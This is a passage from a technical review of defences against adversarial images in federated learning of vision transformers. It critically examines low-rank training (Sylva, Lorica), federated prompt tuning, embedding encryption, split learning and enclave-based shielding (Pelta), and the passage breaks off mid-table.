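| ViT-L | Full | 292.14M | 70.66% | 62.18% | 11.43 GB | 6,380 |
| ViT-L | LoRA | 2.29M | 75.91% | 64.69% | 6.63 GB | 4,900 |
| ViT-L | LoRA-FA | 1.15M | 75.94% | 62.98% | 3.32 GB | 4,390 |

For ResNet-18, a small CNN, the result went the other way: robust accuracy fell from 54.36% with full training to 46.73% with LoRA-FA.

The ViTs' advantage under LoRA may come partly from a poorly tuned full-training baseline. The fully trained ViT-B reaches 64.37% clean accuracy, while Mo and colleagues' centrally trained ViT-B reached 85.5% on the same dataset. The memory figures also look more like estimates than measurements. In them, LoRA-FA uses half as much memory as LoRA for every model, even though the frozen weights take up the same space in both.

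The parameter counts are hard to reproduce too. At rank 4, applying LoRA-FA to every weight matrix in ViT-Base's 12 blocks would train about 332,000 parameters, a third of the reported number. Qi and colleagues don't name the matrices they adapted, and they may have used a higher rank in this test.

### How Sylva and Lorica train

Both systems divide the model into a frozen public backbone, a low-rank module that the clients train together, and a private classifier. Sylva uses LoRA for the shared module and Lorica uses LoRA-FA. One round works as follows:

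1. Each client downloads the shared low-rank module and combines it with the backbone and its own classifier.
2. It attacks its training images with PGD and trains the low-rank module and the classifier for five epochs.
3. It uploads only the low-rank module, and the server combines the uploads.

In Sylva, each client minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = h_y\, \text{CE}\big(f(x_{adv}), y\big) + 20\, \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x_{adv})\big) + 0.001\, \|w^L - w^L_g\|^2$$

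CE is the usual classification loss, computed here on the adversarial image. KL measures how much the model's output changes under attack, as in TRADES. The last term keeps the client's low-rank module $w^L$ close to the shared one, $w^L_g$, much as FedProx does for the whole model.

The factor $h_y$ is meant to give rare classes more weight. For a class with $n_c$ images at the client, it is proportional to $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma^{n_c})$, with $\gamma = 0.9$. This expression equals 1 for one image, 0.154 for ten and 0.1005 for fifty, and hardly changes beyond that. With CIFAR-10 split among 15 clients, each client has about 333 images per class, so all classes get practically the same weight.

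Changing $\gamma$ should therefore make no difference on CIFAR-10, but when Qi and colleagues lowered $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.3, robust accuracy fell from 55.03% to 52.97%. If their code follows the formula, results probably vary by about two percentage points from run to run.

The server gives more weight to clients whose updates resemble those of other clients. It treats each uploaded module as one long vector and finds its five nearest neighbours, using a search structure called a ball tree. If $d_{im}$ is client $i$'s distance to its $m$-th neighbour, its weight is proportional to

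$$n_i \sum_{m=1}^{5} e^{-d_{im}/\sigma^2}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of images it holds and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With $\sigma = 1$ and equal amounts of data, a client whose neighbours are all at distance 1 gets 7.4 times the weight of a client whose neighbours are at distance 3. Like FedWAvg, this rule can sideline a client that holds unusual but valuable data.

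Dishonest clients could exploit Sylva's rule by working together. If six of the 15 clients upload identical modules, their distances to each other are zero. Together they would have 64% of the total weight if the honest clients' neighbours were all at distance 1. Lorica's aggregation is meant to limit the influence of clients that upload arbitrary updates.

After the federated rounds, each client in Sylva retrains a few layers on unaltered images to recover clean accuracy. Sylva scores a set of layers by how much retraining them lowers the clean loss, minus $\beta = 5$ times how much it raises the adversarial loss. (The printed formula gives the clean term the opposite sign, which would penalise reductions in clean loss.) Sylva then ranks layers by Shapley value, the average amount a layer adds to this score when it joins sets of other layers. Computing this exactly would require testing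 every possible set, so Sylva estimates it from 300 random orderings of the layers and retrains the 3% with the highest values.

$\beta$ sets the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 20 lowered clean accuracy from 61.25% to 57.27% and raised robust accuracy from 51.29% to 56.87%. Lorica replaces the Shapley calculation with a small gating network that selects the layers, and Qi and colleagues report that this works better than Sylva's method.

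### Results by dataset and attack

Qi and colleagues tested Sylva with 15 clients and a pretrained ViT-B/16 against three white-box attacks and one grey-box attack. The white-box attacks were FGSM, PGD and SparseFool, which changes only a few pixels. The grey-box attack, PAP, uses the public backbone to build a single pattern that disturbs the early layers, and adds it to every image. The table compares Sylva with the best of nine other methods for each attack. STL-10 has ten classes of everyday objects and GTSRB has 43 kinds of German traffic sign.

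| Dataset | Clean | FGSM | SparseFool | PGD | PGD, best rival | PAP | PAP, best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 59.03% | 52.88% | 52.68% | 55.03% | 46.21% | 51.89% | 48.41% |
| STL-10 | 49.11% | 43.78% | 44.05% | 41.48% | 38.87% | 44.20% | 41.23% |
| GTSRB | 80.49% | 72.63% | 73.78% | 72.40% | 69.90% | 74.30% | 73.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.95% | 27.63% | 28.95% | 26.23% | 25.34% | 28.70% | 28.33% |

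Sylva scores highest in every comparison, but only its lead under PGD on CIFAR-10 is clearly larger than the likely variation between runs. The 29.5% gain in robustness in the abstract is the relative increase from the weakest competing method's 42.50% to Sylva's 55.03%. For Lorica, Qi and colleagues report gains of up to 35.3% in robustness and 55.0% in clean accuracy.

Model size made little difference. Under PGD on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 52.45% for ViT-T and 56.39% for ViT-L. The rank mattered even less. ViT-B's robust accuracy was between 54.86% and 55.42% at ranks 2, 4 and 8, and 53.26% at rank 1.

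The robust and clean accuracies can't have been measured on the same images. On CIFAR-100, a rival method, FedAvg with PGD training, classified 12.45% of unaltered images correctly and 25.27% of images attacked with PGD. An attack that raises the loss should not double a model's accuracy. Perhaps Qi and colleagues counted only images that the model had classified correctly before the attack, in which case Sylva's 55.03% on CIFAR-10 would correspond to about 32% of all test images. They also don't say how much the attacks could change each image, so these figures are not comparable with those of other studies.

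The clients' data were only mildly uneven. Qi and colleagues drew the class shares from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 10, which makes the number of images per class vary by about 30% from client to client. Even at a parameter of 3, the most uneven setting they list, the number varies by about 55%. Full adversarial training of ViTs nearly failed when each client had two classes, and Qi and colleagues' experiments don't show whether low-rank training would do better in that case.

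The savings on real devices are more convincing. Uploading took 0.7 to 0.9 seconds for Sylva's ViT-B, compared with 13.5 to 15 seconds for the full model. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in cars, an epoch took 910 seconds instead of 1,130. The smallest devices in the test had 12 GB of graphics memory, so these results are weak evidence about phones.

### What does the private classifier protect?

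A client attacking another client in Sylva's federation has the public backbone and the shared low-rank module. It lacks the victim's classifier and the few layers that the victim retrained at the end. The classifier has 7,690 parameters for ten classes if it is a single linear layer. This attacker is stronger than the one in Qi and colleagues' grey-box tests, who has only the public backbone, and weaker than their white-box attacker, who has the whole model.

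White-box access gave the attacker little advantage in these results. ViT-B's robust accuracy was 1.9 to 2.7 points higher under grey-box PAP than under white-box PGD on three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.1 points lower under PAP, and ViT-T and ViT-L showed the same reversal. A white-box attacker could also run PAP, so the PGD results do not measure worst-case robustness.

PAP never uses the classifier, so an attacker would build exactly the same pattern if the client published the classifier. The PAP results therefore can't show whether keeping it secret helps. PAP and PGD also differ in method and in whether the attacker knows the low-rank module, so the gap between their results combines several effects.

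Another experiment kept the attacks the same and changed whether clients shared their classifiers. Private classifiers gave higher clean and robust accuracy on average across three ViTs and three datasets. This shows that a classifier fitted to a client's own data works better for that client, and would do so even if every attacker could read it.

There are good reasons to expect little protection from secrecy. Let $h$ be the vector that the backbone passes to a linear classifier, and let $c_j$ be the classifier's weights for class $j$. If an attack changes $h$ to $h'$, the lead of the correct class $y$ over class $j$ changes by

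$$(c_y - c_j) \cdot (h' - h)$$

The attacker controls $h' - h$ through the backbone, so keeping the classifier private hides only the direction $c_y - c_j$. A client that holds the same classes can estimate this direction by training its own classifier on nearly the same backbone. An attacker can also push $h$ as far as possible from its original value without knowing any classifier. *Zero-Sacrifice Lifelong Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* describes attacks of this general kind, which use only a public backbone and mislead models built on it for tasks the attacker doesn't know.

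The effect of keeping the classifier secret could be measured by running the same PGD attack twice, with the same perturbation limit and images, using the victim's classifier in one run and the attacker's in the other. Repeating both runs on models without adversarial training would separate the effect of secrecy from the robustness gained through training. Kim and colleagues' test of FedEM comes closest to this, but it used CNNs, and the attacker lacked only the victim's mixture weights, which are far fewer than a classifier's weights.

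### Training prompts instead of weights

Clients can also leave all the pretrained weights alone and train a few extra input vectors, called prompts. Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FedAPT*, did this for CLIP, a model that compares images with text. It appears to be the only published study of federated adversarial prompt tuning. CLIP's image encoder $I$, here a ViT-B/16, turns the picture into a vector, and its text encoder $T$ does the same for a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". The probability of class $c$ is

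$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(I(x), T(c))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(I(x), T(j))/\tau\big)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the model favours the best match.

On uneven data, a client's adversarial images rarely cross into classes that the client doesn't hold. Prompt training shares this weakness with full adversarial training. Zhai and colleagues therefore give each client a summary of the class names at all clients, which they call the beacon. A small attention network, the generator, combines the beacon with trained text prompts to produce prompts for the image encoder. The same generator produces the prompts for every layer that receives them.

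In each round, clients attack their images with three steps of PGD at a perturbation limit of 1/255, train the text prompts and the generator, and upload both along with their part of the beacon. The server averages the uploads. If its key and value matrices are square, the generator has about 0.9 million weights, close to the LoRA-FA count for ViT-B.

In the main experiment, each client had eight images from each of ten ImageNet classes, and no two clients shared a class. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet alone and the average across ImageNet and 14 other datasets, on which the model had no further training. APT-V, the strongest competing method, trains image prompts directly. DI is a version of the gradient attack that randomly resizes the image at each step.

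| Attack | APT-V, ImageNet | FedAPT, ImageNet | APT-V, all 15 | FedAPT, all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 19.60% | 28.36% | 21.24% | 27.84% |
| DI | 23.29% | 31.64% | 24.28% | 30.32% |
| C&W | 4.44% | 15.63% | 6.93% | 16.92% |

These figures come from attacks limited to 1/255, an eighth of the usual 8/255. When the limit rose to 3/255, FedAPT's lead over the best rival on other datasets shrank from 7.61 points to 5.47, and robust accuracy fell for every method. C&W did much more damage than PGD. Zhai and colleagues give the same limit for all three attacks, but the standard C&W attack has no per-pixel limit, so it may have changed the images more.

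Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Under PGD, FedAPT scored 71.36% on Caltech101, a set of common objects, but only 8.24% on EuroSAT, which is below the 10% expected from guessing at random among its ten classes of satellite image. *Learning Robust Vision-Language Models from Natural Latent Spaces* (Wang, Ding and Mahanti, 2025) describes a related problem outside federated learning, where it is hard to get adversarially tuned prompts to work well on both clean and attacked images across different tasks.

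The beacon accounts for only part of the gain. Removing it lowered robust accuracy by 1.83 points on average when training and testing used the same dataset, and by 3.17 points when the model was trained on ImageNet and tested on other datasets. FedAPT's advantage was largest, at 8.75 points, with ten classes per client, and fell to 0.7 points with 100. When one client had all 1,000 classes, simpler prompt methods did as well or slightly better.

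Every client in FedAPT has the whole model (the trained prompts, the generator and the public CLIP weights), so these white-box results apply directly to attacks by other participants.

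## What can be hidden from the server, and does that stop adversarial images?

Clients can hide weights, gradients or part of the model from the server, but this mainly protects their private images and does little to stop adversarial images made by other clients. This protection is useful because an update can reveal the images it was computed from, and adversarial training can make this leak worse.

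### How adversarial training can expose private images

*Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems* (Zhang, Chen and Li, 2022) considers a malicious server that receives the gradient from one training step on a batch of $N$ images. Earlier attacks adjusted random images until they produced the same gradient. This works for a handful of images but fails for large batches, because the gradient averages the contributions of too many images.

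Zhang and colleagues' attack first recovers a separate feature vector for each image. This is the vector $r_i$ that the network passes to its last linear layer. Let $p_{j,c}$ be the probability that the model gives to class $c$ for image $j$. If no two images in the batch share a class, the gradient for the last-layer weights of image $i$'s class $y_i$ is

$$\Delta_{y_i} = \frac{1}{N}\Big[-(1 - p_{i,y_i})\, r_i + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{j,y_i}\, r_j\Big]$$

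The first term contains the vector the server is trying to recover, and the sum is interference from the other images. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct class for each training image, so $1 - p_{i,y_i}$ shrinks towards zero. Adversarial images lower that probability, which keeps the first term large. In Zhang and colleagues' two-image example, the model gives the first image's class a probability of 0.3 for that image and 0.2 for the other. Apart from the factor $1/N$, the server obtains $-0.7\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2$, which is mostly a multiple of $r_1$.

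In the second step, the server searches for a smooth image whose features point in the recovered direction. On an ordinary model, this search produces meaningless patterns, but on an adversarially trained model it tends to produce recognisable objects. The result is a copy of the adversarial image, which looks almost the same as the private original.

Zhang and colleagues tested five CNNs on ImageNet with batches of 256. They recovered about 3,500 of 5,000 feature vectors almost perfectly with an adversarially trained ResNet-18, but fewer than 1,000 with an ordinary one. With ResNet-50, the reconstructed images had an average perceptual distance of 0.4424 from the originals (lower is better). The best earlier method scored 0.4840 with batches of only eight.

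These results favour the attacker in several ways. Zhang and colleagues placed each target image in five random batches and counted the best attempt. They also assumed that every image in a batch has a different class. In a random batch of 256 images from 1,000 equally common classes, more than a fifth share a class with another image. Most importantly, the server sees the gradient from a single step, whereas in Aldahdooh and colleagues' federated training of ViTs on similar client data, each client took more than 400 steps before uploading, on batches of 24 images from only ten classes. From such an upload, the server would probably recover at best a blend of features for each class.

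None of the models tested was a ViT. The formula holds for any linear classifier, but the server also has to work out which classes are in the batch. Zhang and colleagues infer the classes from the signs of the gradient, which works because their networks' features are never negative. A ViT's features can be negative, so the attack would need another way to find the classes.

### Encrypting a ViT's embeddings

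Clients can protect their uploads by encrypting the ViT's patch and position embeddings. In *Enhanced Security with Encrypted Vision Transformer in Federated Learning*, Aso, Shiota and Kiya (2023) give all clients a common secret key that the server doesn't have. The key defines a random invertible matrix $\mathbf{M}$, which mixes the pixel values within a patch, and a permutation matrix $\mathbf{R}$, which reorders the patches but leaves the class token first. Before uploading, client $k$ replaces its patch embedding $\mathbf{E}_k$ with $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{E}_k$ and its position embeddings $\mathbf{p}_k$ with $\mathbf{R}\mathbf{p}_k$.

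The server can average the encrypted embeddings without decrypting them, because multiplication by a fixed matrix commutes with averaging. For $K$ clients with equal amounts of data,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{M}\mathbf{E}_k = \mathbf{M}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{E}_k\right)$$

Each client downloads the result and multiplies it by $\mathbf{M}^{-1}$ to get the same patch embedding it would have had without encryption. With five clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 89.77% with and without encryption. Aso and colleagues also ran APRIL, an attack that reconstructs private images from a ViT's gradients. It recovered a recognisable picture from the unencrypted gradients but not from the encrypted ones.

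The server can still read every other layer, including the classifier whose gradient Zhang and colleagues exploit. It could therefore recover feature vectors, but using the encrypted embeddings to search for an image that matches them would produce a scrambled picture.

The key is less certain to stay secret. The server sends out the first model unencrypted, so it can compare that model's embeddings with the first encrypted ones it gets back. Training changes a pretrained model only slightly in one round, so matching the position embeddings should reveal the patch order. In ViT-Base, the patch embedding is a square matrix. If it is invertible, multiplying the encrypted version by the inverse of the original gives an estimate of $\mathbf{M}$. Aso and colleagues don't test this attack.

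### Why encryption leaves accuracy unchanged

A model can also stay encrypted while it classifies images, if the images are encrypted to match. *Block-Wise Encryption for Reliable Vision Transformer models* (Kiya, Iijima and Nagamori, 2023) shows why this does not reduce accuracy.

Take a patch with three pixel values, $x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9)$, and an embedding with a single output and the weights $(1, 2, 3)$. The output is $0.2 + 1.0 + 2.7 = 3.9$. Suppose the key moves the first entry of every list to the end. The encrypted weights are $(2, 3, 1)$, the encrypted patch is $(0.5, 0.9, 0.2)$, and the output is $1.0 + 2.7 + 0.2 = 3.9$ again. The same holds for any invertible $\mathbf{M}$, because the encrypted patch is $x\mathbf{M}^{-1}$ and

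$$(x\mathbf{M}^{-1})(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{E}) = x\mathbf{E}$$

Now suppose the picture has three patches and the key swaps the second and third. Their position embeddings swap too, so each patch still gets the correct one. The vectors enter the first block in a different order, but self-attention only passes that order on:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(\mathbf{R}Q)(\mathbf{R}K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)\mathbf{R}V = \mathbf{R}\,\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

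The rest of each block processes each vector separately. The class token stays in first place, so the classifier receives the same vector as before. Kiya and colleagues measured 99.03% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without encryption. Three older image-encryption methods lowered a small CNN's accuracy from 91.55% to between 82.55% and 87.02%.

### Why adversarial images survive encryption

If $f$ is the plain model, $\hat f$ the encrypted model and $T$ the encryption of an image, then the calculation above shows that

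$$\hat f(T(x)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every image } x$$

This includes adversarial images. In the small example, raising the third pixel by 0.04 raises the output by 0.12. After encryption, that pixel is in second place, where its weight is still 3, so the output rises by 0.12 again.

In Aso and colleagues' scheme, every client has the common key and decrypts the whole model in each round, so a dishonest client has the same white-box access as under plain FedAvg.

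Giving each user a separate key doesn't change this. In *Combined Use of Federated Learning and Image Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Image Classification*, Nagamori and Kiya (2023) train a ViT with ordinary FedAvg, and each user then encrypts the finished model with their own key. The user can send encrypted pictures to an untrusted cloud service that runs the encrypted model. With ten clients, accuracy was 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 85.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.8% and 85.1% for conventional training without encryption.

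A client that took part in the training still has the unencrypted model $f$. It can use $f$ to make an adversarial image and put that image in front of another user's camera. The victim's device then encrypts the captured image with the victim's key, and the encrypted model makes the same mistake as $f$.

### Ensembles of ViTs with different keys

A key can affect evasion if each model learns from images encrypted with its own key, because the resulting models compute different functions. *A Random Ensemble of Encrypted Vision Transformers for Adversarially Robust Defense* (Iijima, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) fine-tunes four ViTs this way. Each key shuffles the colour values inside every 16-by-16 patch. To classify a picture, the system encrypts it with all four keys, runs all four models and averages the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10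 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, when the attacker doesn't know the keys.

| Model | Clean | APGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT | 99.03% | 0.00% | 0.85% | 0.00% |
| One encrypted ViT | 97.69% | 93.78% | 0.43% | 0.43% |
| Four encrypted ViTs, fixed average | 98.27% | 98.24% | 1.54% | 1.54% |
| Four encrypted ViTs, random average | 98.20% | 98.22% | 76.50% | 76.29% |

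Without the key, APGD's gradients are nearly useless. Square Attack needs only the model's outputs, and it defeats both versions that lack random selection. The protection against Square Attack therefore comes from the randomness, which may be easy to remove. Four models allow only five different selections, so an attacker could submit each image several times and average the outputs. This would approximate a fixed average of the four models, whose accuracy Square Attack reduces to 1.54%. Iijima and colleagues don't report testing this.

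They compare the 76.29% with the best score in the RobustBench ranking, 71.07%. The comparison isn't fair, because AutoAttack uses full knowledge of the ranked models but lacks the ensemble's keys. The ensemble's accuracy under APGD was 95.65% when the attacker knew one key, 27.86% with two, and 0.26% with all four.

Random selection helps somewhat when only some of the keys leak. Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues gave the attacker two of the four keys in an earlier test of the same design (*Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples*, 2023). The attack succeeded 97.25% of the time against a fixed average and 71.74% against a random one.

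Neither test involved federated learning, which would make the keys hard to protect. A client needs a model's key to encrypt the images it trains that model on, so clients that train all four models know all four keys. A federation could give each client only one key and one model, but two dishonest clients with different keys could pool them. The victim's device would also need all four keys to classify a picture, unless a trusted server classified it instead.

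### Split learning

Split learning divides the model between the client and the server. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, in which the client runs the first layers and sends their output, the activations $z$, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns its gradient with respect to $z$, which the client uses to train its own layers. The server receives activations and labels but no pixels. In the U-shaped version, the client also keeps the last layers, so the server doesn't receive the labels either.

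Activations can still reveal the picture. The server can search for an image that produces the same activations if it knows the client's layers, or train a substitute for them if it doesn't. In SDAR (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a server that follows the protocol uses extra data to learn to imitate the client's layers. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) points out that an earlier attack recovered images only by ruining the client's model, which a client would probably notice.

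Splitting a model changes who can compute adversarial images, but doesn't by itself make the model more robust. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (2025) notes that a split model gives the same output as the original unless someone changes the weights, so the same adversarial images fool it.

A dishonest client lacks the server's layers, but during training it may not need them. It can send the activations of its own picture and receive the gradient $\nabla_z \mathcal{L}$. By the chain rule,

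$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z \mathcal{L}$$

The client can compute the first factor from its own layers, so each exchange gives it the full input gradient for one step of PGD. A 20-step attack would take 20 exchanges with nearly identical activations, which a server that monitors activations might detect. The client stops receiving gradients when training ends. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) explains that classifying new pictures doesn't require them. But in some systems, the server then sends its layers to the clients so that they can run the complete model, which gives every client white-box access.

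Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, study the opposite case, in which the server builds adversarial images against the finished model. They use the U-shaped version, so the server lacks both the first and the last layers. Their attack, SLADV, has two stages:

1. During training, the server trains substitute first layers on its own unlabelled images, so that their outputs resemble the activations the clients send. It also tampers with the gradients it returns, which pulls the clients' first layers towards the substitute.
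2. The server joins the substitute to its own layers. It then alters an image to make the output of this combination as different as possible from the output for the original image, as measured by the cosine between the two.

The second stage doesn't need labels or a classifier. With ten clients training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack lowered accuracy by 35.22 points when the server had 4,096 images from CIFAR-100, and by 20.31 points when it had 128. Two standard transfer attacks, which trained a complete substitute model on 4,096 labelled CIFAR-10 images, lowered accuracy by 23.71 and 25.43 points.

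Much of SLADV's success depends on the server tampering with the gradients it returns. When the server returned unaltered gradients, the drop with 4,096 CIFAR-100 images was only 15.15 points. Stronger tampering increased the drop to 41.58 points but also lowered the model's clean accuracy from about 80% to 77%.

Keeping more layers on the client helped a little. When Fan and colleagues increased the depth of the client's first part from one to four, the drop shrank from 35.22 to 27.47 points. When the server also deepened its substitute, the drop was 30.30 points.

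These figures are hard to compare with other results because the attack could change each colour value by up to 0.3. If the values run from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the usual 8/255 and plainly visible. Fan and colleagues don't report how much random noise of the same size would lower accuracy. The second stage, as described, would also change nothing, because it takes a single step from the unaltered image, where the cosine is at its maximum and its gradient is zero. Their code presumably starts from a slightly altered image.

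Fan and colleagues tested only CNNs. A ViT might be easier to attack this way, since its first layers usually come from a public pretrained model that the server could use as a ready-made substitute.

### Enclaves that hide gradients

Encryption and split learning hide information from the server, but someone who controls a client's device, for instance through malware, can read gradients before they leave it. Several systems therefore run part of the training in an enclave. Most use TrustZone, ARM's enclave technology, which offers only a few megabytes of protected memory.

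*DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) hides the last layers of a network, mainly to defend against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular picture was in the training data. The last layer reveals the most about this, and hiding it alone made the attack no better than guessing but reduced performance by 3%.

*PPFL* (Mo, Haddadi and colleagues, 2021) uses enclaves on both the clients and the server, which hides the updates at both ends. To fit into the enclaves' small memory, the system trains the network one layer at a time. It increases the client's processor time by up to about 15%, its memory use by up to about 18% and its energy use by up to about 21%.

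*Shielding Federated Learning Systems against Inference Attacks with ARM TrustZone* (Ait Messaoud, Nitu and colleagues, 2022) introduced GradSec, which hides only the layers that a given attack needs. On LeNet-5, a five-layer CNN, hiding the second layer stopped image reconstruction and hiding the fifth stopped membership inference. DarkneTZ can only hide adjacent layers, so it has to hide layers two to five to stop both attacks. GradSec hides only layers two and five, which takes 30% less protected memory. Against a third attack, which infers private traits such as gender from several rounds of updates, GradSec hides two layers at a time and changes which two from round to round.

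All three systems hide weight gradients, but an evasion attacker needs input gradients, so the best layers to hide may differ. DarkneTZ, for example, leaves the first layers readable. An attacker could alter a picture until the output of those layers is far from the original, much as SLADV does with the layers it can read. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (2024) accordingly lists PPFL and GradSec as privacy systems and separates them from Pelta, which uses an enclave on the client to make adversarial images harder to build.

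## How does hiding the first layers in trusted hardware block the attack?

Hiding a ViT's first layers in an enclave stops the device's owner from reading the patch embedding, which is needed for the last step in computing an input gradient. In *Pelta*, Queyrut and colleagues built a defence of the same name on this idea, following an earlier workshop version by Queyrut, Bromberg and Schiavoni (2023). In their tests, it raised a ViT-L/16's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 1.2% to 99.2% against PGD. However, the attacker in those tests replaced the missing step with a random calculation and did not try to learn the real one.

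### What an enclave protects

TrustZone divides a device into two worlds that share one processor. The normal world runs the ordinary operating system and apps, while the secure world runs its own small operating system and a few trusted applications. Amacher and Schiavoni (2019), in *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone*, explain that each memory request carries an extra bit that marks its world, and the hardware refuses requests from the normal world for secure memory. An ordinary app can only call the functions that a trusted application offers and read the result, so even someone who controls the ordinary operating system can't read secure memory.

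Intel's equivalent for PCs and servers is SGX. Intel says SGX encrypts its protected memory, guards it against tampering and isolates it from the operating system. TrustZone doesn't encrypt its memory, so *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Physical attacks matter in federated learning because a dishonest client usually has the device in their hands. A software bug in a single trusted application can also compromise the whole secure world, as Amacher and Schiavoni point out.

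Before sending secret weights to a client, the server must verify through attestation that a real enclave will receive them. Otherwise, the client could imitate an enclave in ordinary software and read the weights. In a typical scheme, the device computes a fingerprint of the enclave's code and signs it with a key that the device's owner can't extract. If both the fingerprint and signature are valid, the server sends the weights through an encrypted channel. *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (2022) reviews how SGX, TrustZone and other enclaves support attestation.

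### Where the 30 MB limit comes from

Queyrut and colleagues rule out the simplest defence, hiding the entire model, because TrustZone enclaves may have only 30 MB of memory. At four bytes per weight, ViT-B/16 takes up about 346 MB and ViT-L/16 about 1.2 GB, not counting intermediate results.

The 30 MB figure is a default in OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world. OP-TEE reserves 32 MB, uses 1 MB itself, sets aside 1 MB for exchanging data with the normal world and leaves the rest to trusted applications. In 2019, however, Amacher and Schiavoni couldn't allocate more than 3 MB to any one application.

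Servers can have far more secure memory. Kunpeng's *Secure Memory Configuration*, a guide to ARM-based servers, gives 128 MB as an example for conventional devices and a maximum of 512 GB for data centres. Intel capped SGX memory at 256 MB on older server processors but now lists up to 512 GB per processor. A hospital that trains on its own server could therefore hide a whole ViT-L/16. On a phone, other apps cannot use memory that the secure world reserves at start-up, so hiding only a small part of the model is more attractive.

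### What Pelta's attacker can do

The attacker in Pelta is the honest-but-curious client described earlier, who follows the protocol but examines their own copy of the model. They can run any image through it and read the weights, activations and gradients of every clear layer, meaning every layer outside the enclave.

Queyrut and colleagues assume that the server is honest and that nobody can break the enclave. They exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing. They also assume the device computes gradients whenever it runs the model, as it does during training. This helps the attacker, who can read the gradients at the clear layers directly from memory.

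### The missing factor

Suppose a network has three layers, and let $J_l$ be the matrix of derivatives of layer $l$'s output with respect to its input. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = J_1^\top J_2^\top J_3^\top\, \nabla_{o} \mathcal{L}$$

where $o$ is the network's output. The device computes this product from right to left, starting at the loss and working back towards the image.

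Hiding only layer 2 doesn't stop an attacker whose client takes part in training. To update layer 1, the device needs the gradient at that layer's output, $J_2^\top J_3^\top \nabla_o \mathcal{L}$, so the enclave has to release it. The attacker can then multiply it by $J_1^\top$, which they know, to get the exact input gradient. Hiding only the last layer fails for the same reason. If the device never trained layer 1, the enclave would not need to release the gradient, and hiding a middle layer would block the calculation too.

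Pelta hides layer 1 instead. Only the image comes before that layer, and the device doesn't train the image, so the enclave never has to release an input gradient. The attacker gets only $J_2^\top J_3^\top \nabla_o \mathcal{L}$.

In a ViT, the first layer is the patch embedding, and the loss gradient with respect to the pixels of patch $i$ is $g_i\,\mathbf{E}^\top$, where $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the patch's vector. The attacker has $g_i$, but $\mathbf{E}$ stays inside the enclave, so they know how the patch vectors should change to raise the loss but not which pixel changes would do that.

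The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows how hiding the embedding weakens the attack. Its score is $2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5$, and a picture with both pixels at 0.6 scores 0.1, which means "dog". Suppose a hidden embedding computes $z_1 = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ and $z_2 = -x_1 + x_2$, and the clear part computes the score as $z_1 + z_2 - 0.5$. The attacker can see that lowering $z_1$ and $z_2$ would lower the score. If they guess that each $z$ simply follows its own pixel, they darken both pixels by 0.04, but the score falls only to 0.06, which still means "dog". If they knew the real embedding, they would darken the first pixel and brighten the second by 0.04 each, which lowers the score to $-0.02$ and changes the label to "car".

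### The shielding algorithm

Pelta treats a model as a graph that links each calculated value to its parents, the values that went into it. The algorithm works backwards through the graph:

1. The defender selects the deepest value to hide. In a ViT, this is $\mathbf{z}_0$, the stack of vectors that enters the first block.
2. The algorithm puts that value in the enclave and looks up its parents.
3. If a parent is the input image, the algorithm also hides the local derivative, which describes how the value changes with the pixels.
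4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for each parent until it reaches the image and the trained parameters.

For a ViT, the enclave therefore cuts the image into patches, multiplies them by $\mathbf{E}$, and adds the class token and position embeddings. It hides the weights for these steps, the intermediate results and their gradients. The weights must be secret too, because the derivative of a patch vector with respect to its pixels is $\mathbf{E}$ itself.

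The class token and the position embeddings don't appear in the formula for the input gradient. Queyrut and colleagues hide them anyway, so that an attacker who compares images with the enclave's output can't work out $\mathbf{E}$ with certainty. The algorithm lists that output, $\mathbf{z}_0$, as hidden too, but the first block runs outside the enclave and needs it as input. In their description of how the system would run, the enclave therefore passes $\mathbf{z}_0$ to the clear layers, where the device's owner could read it.

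For the CNNs, the enclave runs the first convolution. It also runs the batch normalisation and ReLU in the ResNets, and the padding that follows the convolution in the BiT models.

### Counting what the enclave holds

Queyrut and colleagues report that Pelta hides 1.34% of ViT-L/16 and needs 15.16 MB of enclave memory. The percentage appears to be about four times too high. ViT-L/16 uses vectors of length 1,024, and its hidden parameters are:

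| Hidden part | Parameters |
|---|---|
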